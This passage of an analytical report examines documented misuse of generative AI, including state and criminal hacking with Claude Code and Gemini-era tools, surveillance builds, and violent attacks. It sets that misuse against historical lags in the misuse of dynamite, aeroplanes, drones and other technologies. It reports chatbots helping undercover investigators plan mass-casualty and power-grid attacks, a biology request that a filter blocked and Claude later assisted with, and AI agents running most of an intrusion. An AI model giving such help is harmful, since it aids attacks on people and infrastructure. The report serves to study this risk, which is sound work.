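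The scores are low partly because Anthropic closed several accounts before they could build a following. But the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, also describes no breakthrough among propagandists who used Google's Gemini models.

### Surveillance

This report counts surveillance as harm when a government uses it to find people it means to coerce, though watching people does not in itself injure, coerce, rob or deceive them. Most of the cases Anthropic describes are of this kind. In one, an account linked to Chinese police used Claude to produce guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing petitions or summoning them for interrogation.

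In Mali, one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, it can produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic closed the account, but the system still runs on local computers with a different model.

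China already had large surveillance agencies, so AI mostly saved them labour. A Chinese unit that watches religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, but now consists of one office that produces thousands of investigations a month. AI may matter more in a country like Mali, whose intelligence service would otherwise have had to find a team of engineers or buy a system from abroad.

### Cyberattacks up to 2025

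ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Before the end of December, members of criminal forums were posting malicious programs that they said it had helped them write. The first public evidence of use by state hackers came in February 2024, when Microsoft and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, named five groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. These groups used ChatGPT mainly for research, translation and small programming jobs. Criminal use appears in the public record more than a year before state use, but state hackers may have started earlier than the record shows, because they don't boast on forums as criminals do.

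At first, attackers used AI only for advice or to write code that they ran themselves. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that by November 2025 they were also using malware that queried an AI model while running and changed its behaviour in response. Other attackers let AI agents, which can run commands themselves, carry out much of an attack. In August 2025 Anthropic described a lone criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

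That November Anthropic disclosed a more automated campaign, which it had detected in September and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Claude Code looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote programs to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at a handful of points, such as to approve moving to the next stage.

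Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The AI also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Anthropic then studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) summarises the results. About 67 percent of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5 percent used it for the harder task of moving through a network they had already entered. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33 percent of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 percent in the second.

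The rise from 33 to 56 percent may be real, but it could also come from a change in which accounts Anthropic studied, since it included only the 832 for which it had enough detail. Suppose it studied 100 accounts in the first half and 33 were dangerous. If it found 33 dangerous accounts again in the second half but left out 41 of the 67 others as too minor to examine, the dangerous share would rise to 56 percent even though the number of dangerous accounts stayed the same.

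The study also found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but a count of techniques does not show how well anyone used them. The Chinese campaign used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk attackers, but was far more automated than their attacks.

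### Cyberattacks in 2026

In May 2026 Google reported the first case it knew of in which attackers had a "zero-day" exploit probably developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. Several criminals were planning to use this one to attack many victims at once through a popular tool for managing computers. It got past the tool's second login check, though the criminals would still have needed a valid password. Google warned the tool's makers and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

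Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model, though it did not think the model was Gemini. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of AI. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, which a person could have discovered first. Google thought AI had found it because the flaw was a logic error in the targeted software, and language models find such errors more easily than older scanning tools do.

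Anthropic's September 2026 report covers hackers of several types, all active between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attacker | Use of AI | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | Rebuilt its malware automatically, stole mail and data | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe |
| Chinese-speaking spies, two of them undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations |
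| Criminals linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters | Stole data and threatened to publish it | In one breach, about 200 customers of a software company |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Repeated one successful attack against AI companies | About 30 companies in four days |
| French-speaking political hacker, working alone | Broke into political groups and exposed their supporters | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached |

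In the last of these, a single hacker attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management service. Some of the records listed people's political opinions. The hacker combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks and built a search engine on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who runs a site. Anyone could use it to look up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

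Anthropic writes that the method it saw in the 2025 Chinese state campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download software that organises AI agents in much the same way, and some of the criminals and the lone political hacker used it. The hacker's campaign began about six months after Anthropic detected the Chinese one.

The evidence suggests that lone operators were soon able to run campaigns of a kind that Anthropic had first seen in full from a state group. It does not prove that private hackers copied that group. The extortionist of August 2025 was already using Claude Code against many victims before Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign, and others may have had the same idea independently.

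Anthropic adds that people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results. In several of the worst breaches, a person directed every step. Most attackers used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and flaws the victims had not fixed, although the political hacker also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. AI mainly saved them time and labour, and some breaches took only two or three hours.

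Reports of such attacks multiplied during the year. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) described an attack system with dozens of agents, used in one of three campaigns that the security firm TrendAI had analysed. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own. The table gives the counts from *AI Hacking Incidents*.

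| Year | Reported incidents | AI carried out at least part of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

These are counts of published reports, as the site notes, so some of the growth must come from companies looking harder and publishing more. Only 57 of the 289 incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers. But the growth in the last column is probably too steep for more reporting to explain all of it.

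Kidwai (2026) reports in *Google Issues Ominous Warning* that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier. He does not say how many of these involved AI. Attackers may have used AI to find more flaws, or investigators may have become better at noticing attacks.

### Violence and weapons

On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, killing himself and slightly injuring seven people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. That May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Investigators said that he too had consulted an AI chatbot about explosives. Neither case shows that the attacker needed the help, and the soldier, who belonged to the army's special forces, may already have known about explosives.

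In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. OpenAI had blocked the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026). *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) says an investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones* found that the shooter had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the shooting (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026).

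Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of the internet, knows of more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, since people committed similar attacks long before chatbots existed.

The link to AI also varies in strength. In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts said that a teenager charged with killing his mother and brother had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). The request may reveal something about his state of mind, but it does not show that he got practical help. The same month, police in Montreal arrested another teenager who they allege used AI, possibly to plan an attack on a school. Most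 details of that case are still secret, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026).

Chatbots could probably help more attackers than have asked them so far. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports a test in which American federal investigators posed as members of the public. Four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, helped them plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid. The test shows that the companies' protections can fail, but it does not show how much the answers would have added to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

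Armed forces have used generative AI mostly to process information and write software. In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israel's army reportedly used commercial models to transcribe and translate intelligence. Its better-known targeting programs, which suggested people and buildings to attack, sorted existing data and were not generative AI.

Anthropic describes six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude instead of software engineers to write guidance programs for rockets and missiles. It test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. A researcher with links to Chinese military institutes built software for deciding which air defences to attack first, then changed the software's standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic does not report that any of these weapons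 or programs were used in battle. In a separate case, a user linked to Iran compiled public information into recommendations for targeting American warships, but Anthropic reports no attack based on them.

### Biology

Anthropic also published five cases of working scientists using Claude for dual-use biological research in countries where the company does not offer its service. It does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

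Two cases involved research on making viruses more dangerous or better adapted to mammals. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, but Claude later helped edit some of the project's documents. In the other, a researcher used older, weaker models to plan bird flu experiments. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical.

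In the third case, someone used a newer model to draft a whole grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which the researchers studied mainly as possible medicines.

None of these uses was hostile. Work of this kind can lead to vaccines and painkillers, and Anthropic writes that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that scientists want to use AI for work that could be dangerous if malicious people did it, and that a company often cannot tell from a conversation who is doing the work. Estimates of the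 risk of AI-aided bioterrorism have to rest on other evidence.

### How much company reports can show

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies that sell AI, and they choose what to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. It does not report how many accounts it examined, so nobody can use the cases to work out how common misuse is.

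The companies also have commercial interests. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) warns about attackers and promotes a Google security product on the same page. In its September report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying its models. But a company that reports harm done with its own product risks bad publicity and lawsuits, which gives it a reason to say less.

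Each AI company sees only its own users, and only part of what they do. Anthropic can see someone write propaganda but not who reads it, and it cannot see what people do with models they run on their own computers. It found no misuse of its most capable models except by one competitor trying to copy them. The stronger protections on those models may have worked, or some users may have hidden their purpose and gone undetected.

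Uplift is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what the same person would have done without AI. Anthropic tries to judge it by the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no comparable group of attackers who worked without AI. ShinyHunters had been stealing data on a large scale since 2020, before ChatGPT existed. AI probably let the gang's affiliates work faster, but some of their thefts would have happened anyway. The case for large uplift is stronger for the lone French-speaking hacker, who did work that would once have taken a team, but Anthropic does not say how skilled the hacker already was.

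### The dates so far

| Date | Fake images and voices | Text and code |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 2014, Goodfellow's method | 2017, the transformer, the design behind modern language models |
| General availability | January 2018, face-swapping app | November 2022, ChatGPT |
| First hostile use by a state actor | By 2020, Russia | By early 2024, five groups of hackers |
| First hostile use by a non-state actor | Late 2017, sexual deepfakes | December 2022, criminals |
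| First mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor | None known | None known |

Criminals began using ChatGPT about a month after its release, and the Las Vegas bombing came 25 months after it. A criminal could test a malicious program at home and post it the same evening, while a bomber still had to obtain materials and be willing to hurt people. No mass-casualty attack using generative AI has been recorded, so that lag is at least four years counted from ChatGPT's release and nearly nine counted from the face-swapping app.

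## How long it took, who came first, and why the cases differ

The table compares all the cases, including AI. The number in brackets is the lag in years from general availability to the event. A plus sign marks a censored case, in which the event had not happened by December 2026.

| Technology | Generally available | First state use | First non-state use | First non-state mass-casualty attack |
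|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | 1870 (3) | 1879 (12) | 1910 (43) |
| Poison gas | 1892 | 1914 (22) | Unclear | 1994 (102) |
| Radio, supporting an attack | 1900 | 1904 (4) | 1979 (79) | 2008 (108) |
| Aeroplanes | 1909 | 1911 (2) | 1931 (22) | 1985 (76) |
| Radio, harm through the message | 1920 | 1916 (−4) | 1923 (3) | None (106+) |
| Engineered organisms | 1975 | None (51+) | None (51+) | None (51+) |
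| Public-key cryptography, for ransom | 1991 | 2017 (26) | 2006 (15) | None (35+) |
| Consumer drones | 2013 | 2017 (4) | 2016 (3) | None (13+) |
| AI images and voices | 2018 | 2020 (2) | 2017 (0) | None (8+) |
| AI text and code | 2022 | 2024 (1) | 2022 (0) | None (4+) |

Several of these dates, such as 1979 for radio-controlled bombs, mark the earliest well-documented case, so the true lags may be shorter. The drone entry uses the first lethal attack and leaves out the slightly earlier fires at Ukrainian depots. Sarin has no row because it was never on sale.

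Governments used five of the eight technologies within four years of general availability, counting consumer drones separately from aeroplanes. Much of that speed came from the timing of wars. Dynamite's lag is three years because France and the German states went to war in 1870, and the aeroplane's is two because Italy invaded Libya in 1911. Chlorine had been in bulk production for over twenty years before the trench warfare that began in 1914 gave a general a reason to use it. A state's lag therefore depends on both how soon a suitable war began and how hard the technology was to use.

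Non-state actors took 12 years to start using dynamite for harm and 22 years for aeroplanes, but only three for drones and almost no time for AI. Mass-casualty attacks took at least 43 years, and four of the eight technologies have never been used for one.

### Estimating a typical lag

These figures are hard to average because biotechnology's lag has not ended. Leaving it out would discard one of the longest waits on record, and recording it as 53 years, the time since the technology's invention, would treat 2026 as the year of an attack that did not happen. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method for such data, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

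The method estimates S(t), the share of technologies that non-state actors have still not misused t years after the start:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × ... for every lag up to t

At each lag, n is the number of cases still under observation in which the misuse had not happened before then, and d is the number in which it happens at that lag. A censored case counts towards n until its observation ends, then drops out without lowering S.

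Five of the six lags start from the invention, and the drone's starts from the first cheap ready-to-fly models. The lag for public-key extortion runs from the publication of RSA in 1977 to 2006, and the aeroplane's ends with the first bombing of an airliner in 1933.

| Lag in years | Case | Still waiting (n) | Multiply by | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Consumer drones | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 12 | Dynamite | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
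| 29 | Public-key extortion | 4 | 3/4 | 50% |
| 30 | Airliner bombing | 3 | 2/3 | 33% |
| 53+ | Engineered organisms | 2 | No change | 33% |
| 56 | Sarin | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The median lag, at which S first falls to half, is 29 years. The estimate falls to zero at 56 years only because sarin was the last case left, so this does not mean that every technology is misused within that time.

Cryptography's lag shrinks to 15 years if the count starts in 1991, when PGP gave the public strong encryption, instead of in 1977. Both starting dates are reasonable, but the later one also cuts the median lag in half, to 15 years.

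The median moves so far because there are large gaps between the six cases. With the later date, S stays at exactly 50 percent from year 15 to year 30, so any number in that range splits the cases evenly. Statisticians report 15 by convention, but 25 would describe the same history just as well.

Six cases give only a rough estimate of the median lag. Each lag has an even chance of falling above or below the true median, so the chance that all six fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent. The true median therefore lies between the shortest lag, three years, and the longest, at least 56 years, with 97 percent confidence. Even this range assumes that the cases are a random sample of technologies, but they are all famous ones.

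Counting from general availability means radio and AI can be included, but poison gas has to be left out because nobody knows when a private group first used it. The lags for non-state groups are then 0, 3, 3, 12, 15, 22 and 51+ years, using the shorter of radio's two figures, with a median of 12. The same method gives a median of four years for states. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that non-state misuse has often begun within a few decades, but should not rely on the difference between 12 years and 29.

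Censoring matters more for mass-casualty attacks, because half of the cases are unfinished. The four finished lags are 43, 76, 102 and 108 years, with a median of 89. Including the unfinished cases raises the median to 102.

That figure is even less stable. The 43 years for dynamite end with the *Los Angeles Times* bombing of 1910, which only just reaches a hundred casualties. If the first such attack was instead the Wall Street bombing of 1920, dynamite's lag grows by ten years, yet the median falls from 102 to 76. Biotechnology drops out of the calculation at 51 years, so an attack at 53 years is one event among four waiting cases rather than five, and lowers S by a quarter rather than a fifth. The estimate is too fragile for a forecast because changing one date can move it in the wrong direction.

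### Whether lags are shrinking

The newest technologies have the shortest lags, which suggests that misuse is speeding up, but a fair test needs the same kind of starting date for each one. One reason to count from general availability is that the social effects of inventions "come only after widespread use", as a committee advising the American government wrote in 1937. *Window of Opportunity* (Knapp, 2014) quotes this remark in arguing that governments should act before a technology spreads.

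The non-state lags, in order of the technologies' general availability, are 12 years for dynamite, 22 for aeroplanes, 3 for broadcast radio, 51+ for biotechnology, 15 for cryptography, 3 for drones and 0 for AI. Among the 21 possible pairs of these technologies, the later one had the shorter lag in 14 and the longer lag in six, with one tie. If the order were random, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur nearly three times in ten, so the trend toward shorter lags is weak.

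The trend towards shorter lags also depends entirely on drones and AI. When the other five technologies are compared in pairs, the later one had the longer lag in six of the ten pairs. The lags for governments show no clear trend either, since they were two years for aeroplanes before the First World War and four years for consumer drones a century later.

Drones and AI are also the two cases that most resemble new products made from older technologies. Armed forces had flown drones for decades before 2013, and AI research began in the 1950s. The DJI Phantom and ChatGPT made years of earlier work cheap and easy to use, so one would expect a short lag after their release.

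Older technologies look just as quick if dated this way. Large-scale ransomware appeared less than five years after the launch of bitcoin, the last component it needed. Conversely, dynamite's lag would grow from 12 years to 32 if counted from 1847, when a chemist first made nitroglycerine, the explosive that dynamite packaged more safely.

Including recent technologies creates another bias toward short lags. A product that went on sale in 2013 cannot yet have a lag of more than 13 years before its first misuse. If people have already misused half of the products launched that year and will misuse the rest in the 2040s, a list of known misuses made today would include only the first half. CRISPR, the gene-editing method introduced in 2012, is a slow case so far, but it is easy to overlook because no misuse has happened.

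Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, doubts that technology itself has sped up. She writes that innovation "actually happens pretty slowly" and argues that it only seems faster because inventions now combine in new ways and spread around the world. Even if she is right, a seller can now put a finished product in front of millions of people within weeks, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, whereas Nobel had to build factories. So the wait between sale and first misuse may well have shortened for software, but the record does not show that it has for technology in general.

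### Who came first

States were the first to use dynamite, aeroplanes, radio and industrially produced poison gas for harm. Non-state actors seem to have been first with consumer drones, extortion using public-key encryption, and generative AI. Nobody has yet used an engineered organism for harm. Brobst's rule that terrorists and criminals follow militaries holds for the older technologies and fails for the newer ones. Where it holds, military use gave years of warning. Armies used dynamite nine years before the People's Will did, and Italy bombed Libya 20 years before the first recorded hijacking.

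A simple explanation is that states come first when a technology is expensive and others come first when it is cheap. Gas required chemical works, early aeroplanes needed rich buyers, and the first radio sets went to ships. Drones cost a few hundred dollars, PGP was free, and anyone could open a ChatGPT account. Dynamite seems to be an exception, because it was cheap and openly sold, yet an army appears to have used it first. That may have had more to do with the war of 1870 than with dynamite itself, since armies soon lost interest in it.

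Six of the seven technologies that people have used for harm therefore fit the rule. But the three where non-state actors came first are also the newest, so other changes over the century could explain the pattern equally well. The internet, for example, let criminals reach victims in every country and trade methods with each other.

The result also depends on how broadly one defines a technology. If all drones, or all encryption, counted as one technology, states would come first. The narrower categories used here make non-state actors more likely to come first, because each category begins when ordinary people could buy or download the technology. State hackers are also less likely than criminals to reveal what they have done, so some earlier uses by states may be missing from the record.

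### Open and closed technologies

Cronin attributes the differences between cases to who controls a technology while it develops. In a closed technological revolution, governments and scientific elites restrict access through secrecy, security clearances and patents, and progress depends on costly programmes that last for years. In an open one, companies and hobbyists drive development, and anyone may buy the results and tinker with them. Cronin classes dynamite, radio and the aeroplane as open, noting that each cost its inventor less than $1,000, and nuclear weapons and radar as closed. She dates the present open period from about 1993, when the American government deliberately released technologies such as the internet for commercial use.

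Nuclear fission is an example of a closed technology. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a fission bomb in August 1945, less than seven years later. That was a short lag for a state, and the American programme cost about $2 billion at the time. No non-state group has set off a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since.

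Some terrorist groups have wanted to build a nuclear bomb. Before September 2001, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a dismissed Pakistani nuclear scientist, and told him that al-Qaeda had material for a bomb. Mahmood showed bin Laden a sketch of a bomb. Peter Bergen, who recounts the meeting in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, thinks bin Laden's claim was almost certainly false and that the group had probably bought radioactive waste. Knowledge of the basic design had leaked, but the material, which was harder to get, had not.

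Adding fission to the six lags as a censored case of nearly 88 years would make the median 30 years, whichever starting date one uses for cryptography. Without fission, the choice of starting date halved the estimate. This is another sign of how much the answer depends on which technologies one includes.

The AK-47 rifle counts against the idea that closed development keeps weapons from private groups. It came from a Soviet state programme, and Stiles reports that Cronin herself treats its development as closed. The Soviet army adopted the rifle in 1949 and first used it in combat in 1953, against an uprising in Berlin. It later became the standard weapon of insurgents worldwide. Hammes explains that factories in the Warsaw Pact countries, Egypt and China supplied tens of thousands of the rifles to legal and illegal markets. Its secret origin did not stop it from spreading once several governments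 were mass-producing it and giving or selling it to their friends.

Sarin, too, began in a closed setting, but Aum could make it because the chemistry was in the scientific literature and the ingredients had other uses. Public-key cryptography was developed in secret at GCHQ and openly at Stanford within the same decade. These cases suggest that an outsider's ability to make a working weapon depends mainly on whether it requires something scarce. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large plants can produce, while sarin and the AK-47 required nothing that hard to obtain.

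Openness does not guarantee quick misuse either. The Wrights were bicycle makers when they built their aeroplane, but buyers still needed money and training, and 76 years passed between general availability and a mass-casualty attack. Cronin counts CRISPR among today's open technologies, and no attack using anything made with it is known. Her distinction explains who could get a technology better than it explains who used it, or when.

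### What violent groups look for

Violent groups take up some technologies that anyone can buy and ignore others. According to Hammes's summary of Cronin's list, these groups want weapons that are cheap, simple, and easy to carry and hide, which are the qualities that made consumer drones attractive. They also want weapons that are accessible and effective, preferably ones that suit many settings, work with other technologies, have symbolic force and allow uses their makers did not expect.

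A rival list from 2007, by Clarke and Newman, spells MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Andrew Glazzard and two colleagues compare the lists in CTC Sentinel (2026) and point out that nobody has tested either against evidence. They give the example of the Memopark, a Swiss pocket timer that reminded drivers when their parking would expire. In the 1970s the IRA found it a cheap and reliable way to time a bomb. It did only one job, but it was small and legal.

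Dynamite matches Cronin's list well. Chlorine was cheap and on sale for a century while private groups mostly ignored it, which also fits the list because the gas did not meet the criterion of effectiveness. The Iraqi branch of al-Qaeda tried it in a series of bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that people were dying in the blasts but not from the chlorine.

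The list is too hard to disprove, though. Almost any technology that groups ignored can be dismissed as not "effective", because people usually learn whether a weapon is effective only after somebody has tried it. A proper test would have people score a large set of technologies against the list, including many that nobody has misused, without knowing what happened to them. If technologies with higher scores turned out to have been misused sooner after they became available, the list would have predictive value.

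The uptake of generative AI is harder to explain with the list. It is cheap, simple, multi-purpose and available almost everywhere, and swindlers and hackers started using it at once, but terrorists did not. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells 2025) describes their adoption as relatively slow, and mostly aimed at improving what they already did. Glazzard and colleagues suggest that followers may see machine-written religious propaganda as inauthentic and that groups may fear surveillance. They also note that in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, only 13 percent of people were online in 2025.

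This may be changing. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026. According to CTC Sentinel, she found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Islamic State members had trained them in person.

Researchers also disagree about whether violent groups adopt new technology early or late. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* gives a reason for the late adoption that CREST describes: a failed operation can expose a whole network. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, likewise criticise the common picture of extremists as quick, skilled adopters. But some extremists have adopted technology early. In 1984 Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Texas, set up a computer bulletin board for white supremacists when fewer than one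 American in ten owned a computer.

*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* offers a way to reconcile the two views by dividing adoption into four stages. A group tries a new consumer product early and mostly fails, the manufacturer improves the product for ordinary customers, the group's results suddenly get better, and governments and companies then develop countermeasures. On this account, a group can try a product early but not succeed with it until later.

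Ransomware followed much the same course, from Gpcode's weak keys in 2006 to CryptoLocker's large profits in 2013. Measuring the time to the first attempt for one technology and to the first success for another could create the appearance of a trend where none exists.

### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz asks why some armed forces adopt an innovation while others with the same opportunity do not. His answer, which he calls adoption capacity theory, is that each innovation requires a certain amount of money and organisational change. The money required depends largely on the cost of each unit. The change is hardest when an innovation threatens an organisation's main task or the status of its leading members.

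*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was devoted to battleships, so it used carriers mainly to launch aircraft that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

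Horowitz also argues that technologies with commercial uses spread faster than purely military ones, because businesses have already paid for much of the equipment. Poison gas and the atomic bomb fit this well. Britain used an existing industry to answer Germany's chlorine attack in five months, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb.

Horowitz's theory works less well for weapons that a state acquired but did not use. Germany made nerve agents in the Second World War and the Soviet Union worked on engineered germs, but neither is known to have used them in war. Horowitz tries to explain who can adopt a weapon, but whether a government uses it also depends on whether it fears retaliation.

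Terrorist groups face similar constraints. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz studied suicide bombing because it is cheap but hard for an organisation to adopt. By an often-quoted estimate, a bomb costs $150, so lack of money should not stop a group from using the tactic. But the group has to recruit people willing to die, train them differently and accept the loss of its own members.

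Hezbollah began its suicide bombing campaign in November 1982, when it was a new organisation with no settled way of fighting. Older groups such as the IRA, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and the Basque group ETA took many years to adopt the tactic or never did. The PLO adopted it only during the uprising that began in 2000. The IRA forced other people to drive car bombs by threatening their families, which Horowitz does not count as adoption. Al-Qaeda had money and volunteers, but it sent members to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998.

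Horowitz concludes that young groups adopt disruptive methods more readily than old ones, especially if they have links to a group that already uses them. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli rework his analysis to correct what they saw as design problems, and find that suicide bombing does not support his theory. They put more weight on tactical need, arguing that groups turn to suicide bombing to overcome enemies with better technology. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, they also object that age is a poor measure of a group's flexibility and that size would be a better one.

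The best-known cases don't show whether a group's age or its need for a new method mattered more. Hezbollah was young, but it was also fighting Israel's far better equipped army. The IRA, an older group, had less need for suicide attacks because it could already hit many of its targets with remote-controlled bombs. Islamic State's use of drones is just as hard to interpret, because the group was both new and under attack from the air.

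Explanations that rely on money fit Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State less well. Aum had great wealth and many scientists but killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. Between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard gas, which Germany had first used in 1917, but only at low concentrations, according to CTC Sentinel. Both groups adopted a chemical weapon without becoming good at using it, so resources can make a first attack come sooner without making a massacre likely.

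These explanations largely leave out what people want. In *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism*, Büscher and Kusche treat misuse as something people discover by looking at an ordinary product with harmful intent. They add that this kind of creativity is necessary for a new method of attack but not sufficient. This helps explain the cases in which people had access to a technology long before they used it for harm. Aeroplanes had carried passengers for decades before militants saw a hijacked airliner as a way to free prisoners, and for decades more before al-Qaeda saw one as a bomb, although neither idea required a new invention.

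Each long lag can thus seem to have had a single cause: hijackers lacked a motive, extortionists lacked a means of payment, and al-Qaeda lacked fissile material. Such causes are easy to identify afterwards, but Young and Yung were unusual in identifying the extortionists' in advance, when they wrote about electronic money in 1996, 17 years before CryptoLocker.

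## Past forecasts of misuse and how they turned out

Young and Yung's forecast came true, but people remember such warnings and forget the ones that did not. A fair test of expert judgement therefore needs to include both kinds, and each forecast needs a deadline. The test also needs a baseline. The simplest is a base rate, since an expert who cannot forecast more accurately than that adds little.

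### Attacks with unconventional weapons

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent 132 security experts a questionnaire about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Eighty-five replied, including former defence secretaries and weapons inspectors. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), he warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll".

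In one question, Lugar asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world, whoever carried it out. The biological and chemical questions were about a major terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities", but he did not define "numerous". A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material, and the radiological question was about one "that affects a major portion of a city".

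| Attack within ten years | Experts' median | Experts' average | Simple base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 20% | 29% | 8% |
| Biological | 20% | 33% | 13% |
| Chemical | 15% | 31% | 35% |
| Radiological | 40% | 40% | 13% |

The last column gives the base rates that anyone could have calculated in 2005 with the Jeffreys prior, counting years from 1946 for nuclear attacks and from 1970 for the others. The only attack before 2005 that it includes is Aum Shinrikyo's on the Tokyo subway. If the eight deaths at Matsumoto also count as "numerous", the chemical base rate rises to 51 percent.

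*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a review for a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, reports that none of the attacks had happened by 2024. This is true only if we leave out the chlorine bombs in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, whose victims died from the blasts rather than the chlorine.

If those bombs do not count, the base rate was closer to the outcome than the experts' median on three questions, and the experts were closer on the chemical one. This is a poor test, though, because when every answer is "no", the lowest forecast is always the closest, and a forecast of zero on all four questions would have beaten both.

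Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of some such attack was as high as 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. Treating the four risks as independent and combining the medians gives similar figures, 48 and 67 percent, but Lugar wrote that the risks were not independent and should not be combined this way. The chemical median of 15 percent is probably a mistake, because the reviewers counted only 35 of the 80 answers below 20 percent in Lugar's chart, so the median must have been at least 20.

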